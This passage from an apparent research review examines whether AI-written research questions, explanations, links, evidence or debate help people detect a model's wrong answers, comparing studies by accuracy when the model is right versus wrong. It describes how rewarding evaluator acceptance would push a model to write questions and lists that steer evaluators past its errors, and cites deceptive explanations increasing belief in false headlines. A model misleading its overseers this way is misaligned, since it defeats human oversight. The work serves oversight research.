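A reward for acceptance favours the routine check over the diagnostic one, which a reward for accuracy would favour. Training for acceptance would make questions more common if they tend to end in agreement, and wrong answers pass those questions easily. It would also favour questions that assume the consultant's mistake and lists that omit the decisive point. This can happen even if the model writes nothing false and doesn't plan to deceive anyone.

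This would be hard for an evaluator to notice. They may be wary of a one-sided argument, but they have little to object to in a list of fair questions with accurate answers. One participant who reached a wrong answer wrote that they had "relied heavily" on the model's suggestions.

The preliminary experiment, in which people chatted with a model, gives another reason to think a guideline could mislead evaluators. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which participants reached the correct answer despite the model's wrong initial guess. In 40, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the correct answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or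 is consistently wrong.

Using a separate author that isn't rewarded when the evaluator accepts the answer would remove the direct incentive. Developers could also reward the author when the evaluator rejects the answer, but the author would then learn to raise doubts about right answers too. That arrangement is close to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found debate more accurate than consultancy on COVID-19 and climate claims.

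The more direct remedy is to reward the question-writer for the evaluator's accuracy. Developers would take problems with known answers, have the model write a question for each, and let some evaluators research the problem with the question and others without it. One possible reward is

ln *q*₁ − ln *q*₀,

where *q*₁ is the probability that an evaluator with the question gives to the correct option, and *q*₀ is the average among evaluators without it. Suppose the consultant is wrong and a question raises the probability on the correct option from 22 to 50 percent. The reward is about 0.82. If a question lowers the probability on a right answer from 88 to 80 percent, the penalty is only about 0.10. The model would therefore gain far more from exposing an error than it would lose by causing a little unnecessary doubt.

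A cruder reward that counts only correct verdicts could encourage persuasion again, because a question-writer could reach the deference baseline by getting the evaluator to accept every answer. To prevent this, the training problems should include about as many wrong answers as right ones, so that accepting every answer scores only about 50 percent.

The writer could also learn to hint at the answer. A question such as "Isn't this promise unenforceable because nobody wrote it down?" will improve the evaluator's accuracy when the writer is right, but the evaluator is then deferring to a second consultant and will repeat the writer's mistakes. Developers would need to test the trained writer on problems it gets wrong and see whether its questions make evaluators more or less accurate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes a related measure, the agent score difference, for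 how strongly an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. For guidelines, this could mean comparing a model's score when it writes honest questions with its score when it tries to mislead.

Cost is another obstacle. At $17.50 per research session, 10,000 sessions would cost $175,000, and one person's verdict is a noisy measure of a question's quality. Developers would be tempted to replace the human evaluator with a weaker language model. But Recchia and colleagues note that studies have found confirmation bias in language models too, and a model may misread a web page differently from a person with no medical training. If developers trained a question-writer on model evaluators, they would still need to show that it works with human ones.

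## Guidelines compared with explanations, evidence and opposing arguments

If a model can't write good research questions, it could still help evaluators by explaining its answer, showing the web pages behind it, or arguing for both options. Researchers have tested all three methods on people, mostly with factual claims. Several studies report accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

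The split matters because help that only makes people more trusting can still raise overall accuracy if the model is usually right.

Write *r* for an evaluator's accuracy when the model is right and *w* for their accuracy when it is wrong. With two options, the evaluator accepts a share *r* of the right answers and a share 1 − *w* of the wrong ones. The difference between these shares is

*r* − (1 − *w*) = *r* + *w* − 1.

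We can call this the discrimination score. It is 0 for someone who accepts every answer or decides by coin toss, and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. An evaluator needs a score above 0 to beat the deference baseline, but even a good score doesn't guarantee it.

### Explanations and retrieved passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with passages from Wikipedia. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people try to write claims that fool others. One true claim was about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune and how many moons it has.

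The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation from ChatGPT, both, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same ten paragraphs, and the verdict in its single explanation was right for 78 percent of the claims.

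People with the explanation got 74 percent of the claims right, people with the passages 73 percent, and people with neither 59 percent. Participants spent about one minute on each claim when they had the explanation and two and a half minutes when they had the passages.

On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, however, people given its explanation were right only 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for unaided people and 54 percent for people given the passages. On the claims that ChatGPT got right, the explanation group did best, at 87 percent compared with 79 percent for the passages group. The discrimination score was 0.10 for unaided people, 0.22 with the explanation and 0.33 with the passages.

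These groups were small. Si and colleagues describe the fall from 49 to 35 percent as significant, but the printed means and standard deviations suggest a two-sided p-value of about .10. The gap between the explanation and the passages is better supported, with a p-value of about .03.

Adding the explanation to the passages seems to have undone some of the passages' benefit. People with both were right on 43 percent of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54 percent for people with only the passages. The people with both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably did read the passages. Everyone in the main part of the guideline experiment was in a similar position, because they had read the consultant's argument before they started their research.

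People who had only the explanation could still catch some errors. In about 41 percent of the cases where they overruled a wrong explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that a man died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both details. A stronger model would probably contradict itself less often, so evaluators would have this clue less often.

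An explanation can also do more harm than a wrong verdict alone. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged news headlines. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong label without an explanation did.

### Links that most people did not open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and source links separately. Each of 308 participants got eight hard factual questions, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers used ChatGPT to write Theta's answers and took the links from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models.

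Theta was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both:

| What Theta gave | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the rows are more informative. The explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right, while the links helped in both cases.

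The best choice for overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Adding an explanation to the links raises accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when Theta is wrong. Links with an explanation therefore give higher overall accuracy than links alone once the model is right more than about 57 percent of the time, even though people catch fewer errors. Developers who choose a form of help by its overall accuracy could end up with one that makes oversight worse.

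Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible, so links can increase trust even when nobody reads them. A list of research guidelines might have the same effect on an evaluator who reads the questions but doesn't look anything up.

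Here too, people did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's 12 did. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave the country about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is roughly half. People were right 30.3 percent of the time on those three questions and 16.7 percent of the time on the other nine. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier. Even so, about 70 percent of people accepted a wrong answer that conflicted with its own explanation. A guideline such as "What share of South America's population lives in Brazil?" might have led more of them to do the division.

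### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's output caused over-reliance. The assistant checked single sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini models. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Nine groups of raters saw different versions of this output, and a tenth worked without it.

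The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62 percent or lower. The assistant judged 60.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 69.3 percent for raters working without its help.

Search results with selected quotations worked best. They raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unaided raters (64.0 against 61.5 percent). When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86 percent where it was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

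The assistant's verdict did not cause significant over-reliance on its own, but it did when it came with a confidence level or with evidence and reasoning. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference in either case, so the benefit seems to have come from selecting the relevant passages, which a research guideline leaves to the evaluator.

In this study, combining people with the assistant also beat the deference baseline, which few other studies have shown. The researchers accepted the assistant's verdict when it was confident and sent the remaining sentences to people. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was 89.3 percent when unaided people judged the remaining sentences, and 91.3 percent when people had the search results and quotations. Both combined figures use the majority verdict of several raters.

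Guidelines might also help more if people reviewed only the model's low-confidence answers. Participants in the guideline experiment reviewed every answer, so they spent much of their effort checking answers that were already right. A larger share of the low-confidence answers would probably have been wrong. But this arrangement relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether an answer is right, and nobody would review the wrong answers it gave with high confidence.

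The benefit of the evidence did not last. By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy (p = .004). Help that works for new evaluators may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones.

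### Options and subtasks from newer models

The most recent of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond fact-checking. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions, while others required people to recognise unsafe plans by AI agents or deception by a model. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

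They tested two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave its three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Help | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76.3% → 83.6% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
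| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 77.6% → 89.1% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

(The figures for cases where the model was right are arithmetic from other numbers in the paper.)

The subtasks raised overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. People were also worse with help at judging detailed unsafe plans, a task central to oversight. They judged 89.7 percent of these plans correctly without help, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's answers, and 84.9 percent with Gemini's subtasks.

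When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its answers on the screen was right, people rarely picked the right one. Among those who picked a listed answer, 11 percent chose correctly on a dataset about lying models and 16 percent on a dataset about emotional intelligence, which is worse than picking at random from three answers. The researchers had hidden the ranking, so people must have found Sonnet's preferred answer or its rationale more convincing.

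Gemini's subtasks resemble research guidelines because they divide a problem into smaller questions, but Gemini usually answered those questions itself. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and 86.5 percent of sessions had no blanks. People were mostly reviewing the model's work, so we can learn little from the result about questions that people have to answer themselves.

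Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and don't claim that the help caused the differences. They also judged whether a model was right by using an answer the model gave separately, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web for those separate answers but not when helping people. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but the pattern is the same as in the studies of explanations.

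### Questions that did help

At least two studies found that questions helped people. In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Their system rephrased the information behind its classification as a question. People who saw these questions recognised flawed statements better than people who got no feedback and people who got explanations from a system that was always correct.

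In an invented example, someone claims that a new mayor caused a rise in crime because crime rose after she took office. The reader could be given an explanation that one event can follow another without being caused by it, or a question about whether crime could have risen for some other reason. With the question, the reader has to do the last step of the reasoning but gets a strong hint about where to look.

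There are several likely reasons why these questions helped when research guidelines didn't:

- The questions probably pointed to real flaws, because the system knew the correct classification. The guideline writer didn't know whether the consultant was wrong, and experts judged only about 40 percent of its questions useful on the problems where it was.
- People could answer by thinking about the statement in front of them. They did not need to find a source, decide whether to trust it, and apply it to an invented patient or contract.
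- The comparison was easier to win. The control group in the guideline experiment already had the model's full argument and a search engine.

Danry and colleagues report no result for a system that is sometimes wrong, so we can't calculate a discrimination score. If the system misclassified a sound statement as flawed, its question might lead people to see a flaw that isn't there. In *AI-framed questioning*, Microsoft recommends placing such questions beside a model's output, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

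In the other study, by Fan and colleagues on fact-checking briefs, crowdworkers became more accurate when they received questions together with answers. For the Lojban sentence about the funeral, a brief like this would ask what *krixa* means and give the answer. The evaluator would then not have to search for the meaning, a step where they may run out of time or land on a bad page.

Having the model write the answers also brings back the problem that guidelines were supposed to avoid, because the evaluator has to decide whether to trust a second set of claims. Gemini's filled-in subtasks suggest that many people will simply accept them. A quotation from a named source might be safer, since selected quotations worked well for Jain and colleagues. An experiment could compare the three options by giving people the same questions with no answer, an answer from the model, or a quotation.

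### Two arguments before the conversation

Showing people the case for each option is a more direct way to counter confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment in which 192 people discussed hard questions with a language model. The paper identifies the model as GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 in others.

Each participant got four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before chatting with it, while the other half only chatted with it. Everyone gave a probability for each option before and after.

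People started at 55 percent accuracy, slightly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 73 percent (95 percent interval 69 to 77) among those who read the arguments and to 69 percent (65 to 73) among those who didn't. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly in the planned test (p = .43). Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model, which scored 75 percent.

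People who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong (p < .001). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replication. They show the size of the advantage only in a graph, but their other numbers allow an estimate. Each of the 192 people had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (38 percent) answered it correctly. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the four-point gap in overall accuracy implies that accuracy on the questions the model got wrong was about 30 percent without the arguments and 46 percent with them.

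By this estimate, even the better group did no better than chance on those questions. The arguments may have made people less trusting without making them much better at recognising errors. People who read them moved 1.07 in log-odds towards the model's answer, compared with 1.60 for those who did not. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between movement towards right answers and movement towards wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this (p = .48). A small loss of trust can change the verdict of someone who is close to 50 percent.

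In the same experiment, half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if a model did much better by imitating the way they questioned it. Knowing this had no significant effect on their accuracy. Nobody earned the bonus, which required a gain of ten percentage points over the model's usual 75 percent, but one person's conversations brought the model to 84.9 percent. These conversations were unusually long, and Recchia and colleagues think they worked by prompting the model to reconsider its first answer.

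### What opposing arguments cost when the model is right

An evaluator who sees equally confident arguments for both options gets less information about which one is the model's answer. This should make evaluators more accurate when the model is wrong and less accurate when it is right, and Si and colleagues found both effects. Showing two opposing explanations instead of one raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on claims it got right.

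The discrimination score still rose from 0.22 to 0.29, so the two explanations did more than reduce trust. Many participants compared the strength of the two arguments. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, and other participants noticed that both explanations supported the same verdict. A model that can argue well for either side would not provide this clue.

Recchia and colleagues compare their result with a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which used weak language models instead of people as judges. The study compared open consultancy with open debate, in which a second copy of the consultant argues against the first copy's answer. Debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Judges were more accurate with debate when the consultant's answer was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

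Jain and colleagues also tried a one-turn debate, in which raters saw two complete assistant outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters were about as accurate as unaided raters, whether the assistant's own verdict was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the raters may have ignored both outputs. Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations did significantly better.

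### A longer debate about COVID-19

Rahman et al. tested a longer form of debate with human judges, who could question the debaters over several rounds. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These people judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. (The study's climate claims went only to language-model judges.)

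In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds. In the consultancy sessions, the researchers assigned one copy a verdict to argue for, and that verdict was correct about half the time. In both, the researchers gave the models reference sources to cite, so judges saw evidence as well as arguments.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The change under consultancy was small on average because accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the consultant was right but fell from 61 to 37 percent when it was wrong. (These figures combine groups that Rahman et al. report separately.) The discrimination score hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.21, so judges had become more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

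Debate helped people with mainstream views mainly by making them less likely to give up a correct belief. They switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. For people with sceptical views, the advantage of debate over consultancy was smaller and not statistically significant.

A consultant that is right only half the time is easy for debate to beat. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right more often, they would score 84 percent when it was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would then pass the debate group's once the consultant was right about 70 percent of the time. If it was right 75 percent of the time, they would score about 72 percent, which is better than debate but below the 75 percent they would get by always accepting its answer. They would also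 still accept most of its errors.

Nobody appears to have compared debate with research guidelines directly. An evaluator could use both, following guidelines to check the point on which the debaters disagree. The question-writer would also have better information, because two opposing arguments show where the dispute lies, which a single argument may not.

### The studies side by side

The last column of the table below adds the change in accuracy when the model was right to the change when it was wrong. For two-option tasks, this is the change in the discrimination score in percentage points. A positive number means people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

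The rows are not a ranking because the studies differ in several ways. The tasks range from trivia to contract law, and the models from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to the Sonnet and Gemini models in Shi and colleagues' study. Some studies compare help with no help, while others compare it with a bare answer or with people's earlier judgments. The models also differed in accuracy, and researchers often chose items for their difficulty. Some of Shi and colleagues' items had more than two options, so their sums are only a rough guide.

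The older results may also understate over-reliance on current models. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study of debate and consultancy by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. This made the judges less accurate, because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The table has no row for the debate in Rahman et al. because the AI argued for both verdicts, so it gave no single answer that could be right or wrong.

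| Help and study | Compared with | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Si and colleagues) | Claim only | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% | +12 |
| Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | Claim only | 61% → 79% | 49% → 54% | +23 |
| Passages and explanation (Si and colleagues) | Claim only | 61% → 87% | 49% → 43% | +20 |
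| Opposing explanations (Si and colleagues) | Claim only | 61% → 73% | 49% → 56% | +19 |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Bare answer | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% | +6.4 |
| Source links (Kim and colleagues) | Bare answer | 67.2% → 73.4% | 21.8% → 31.8% | +16.2 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | No help | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% | +10.5 |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | No help | 76.3% → 83.6% | 36.7% → 20.6% | −8.8 |
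| Subtasks, mostly filled in (Shi and colleagues) | No help | 77.6% → 89.1% | 36.2% → 21.8% | −2.9 |
| One consultant (Rahman et al.) | Judgment before the session | 61.9% → 83.9% | 60.9% → 37.4% | −1.5 |
| Opposing arguments before a chat (Recchia and colleagues) | Chat only | No clear change | Higher, in an exploratory analysis | Not reported |
| Research guidelines (Recchia and colleagues) | Model's answer and web search | Smaller rise in confidence | No significant difference | Not reported |
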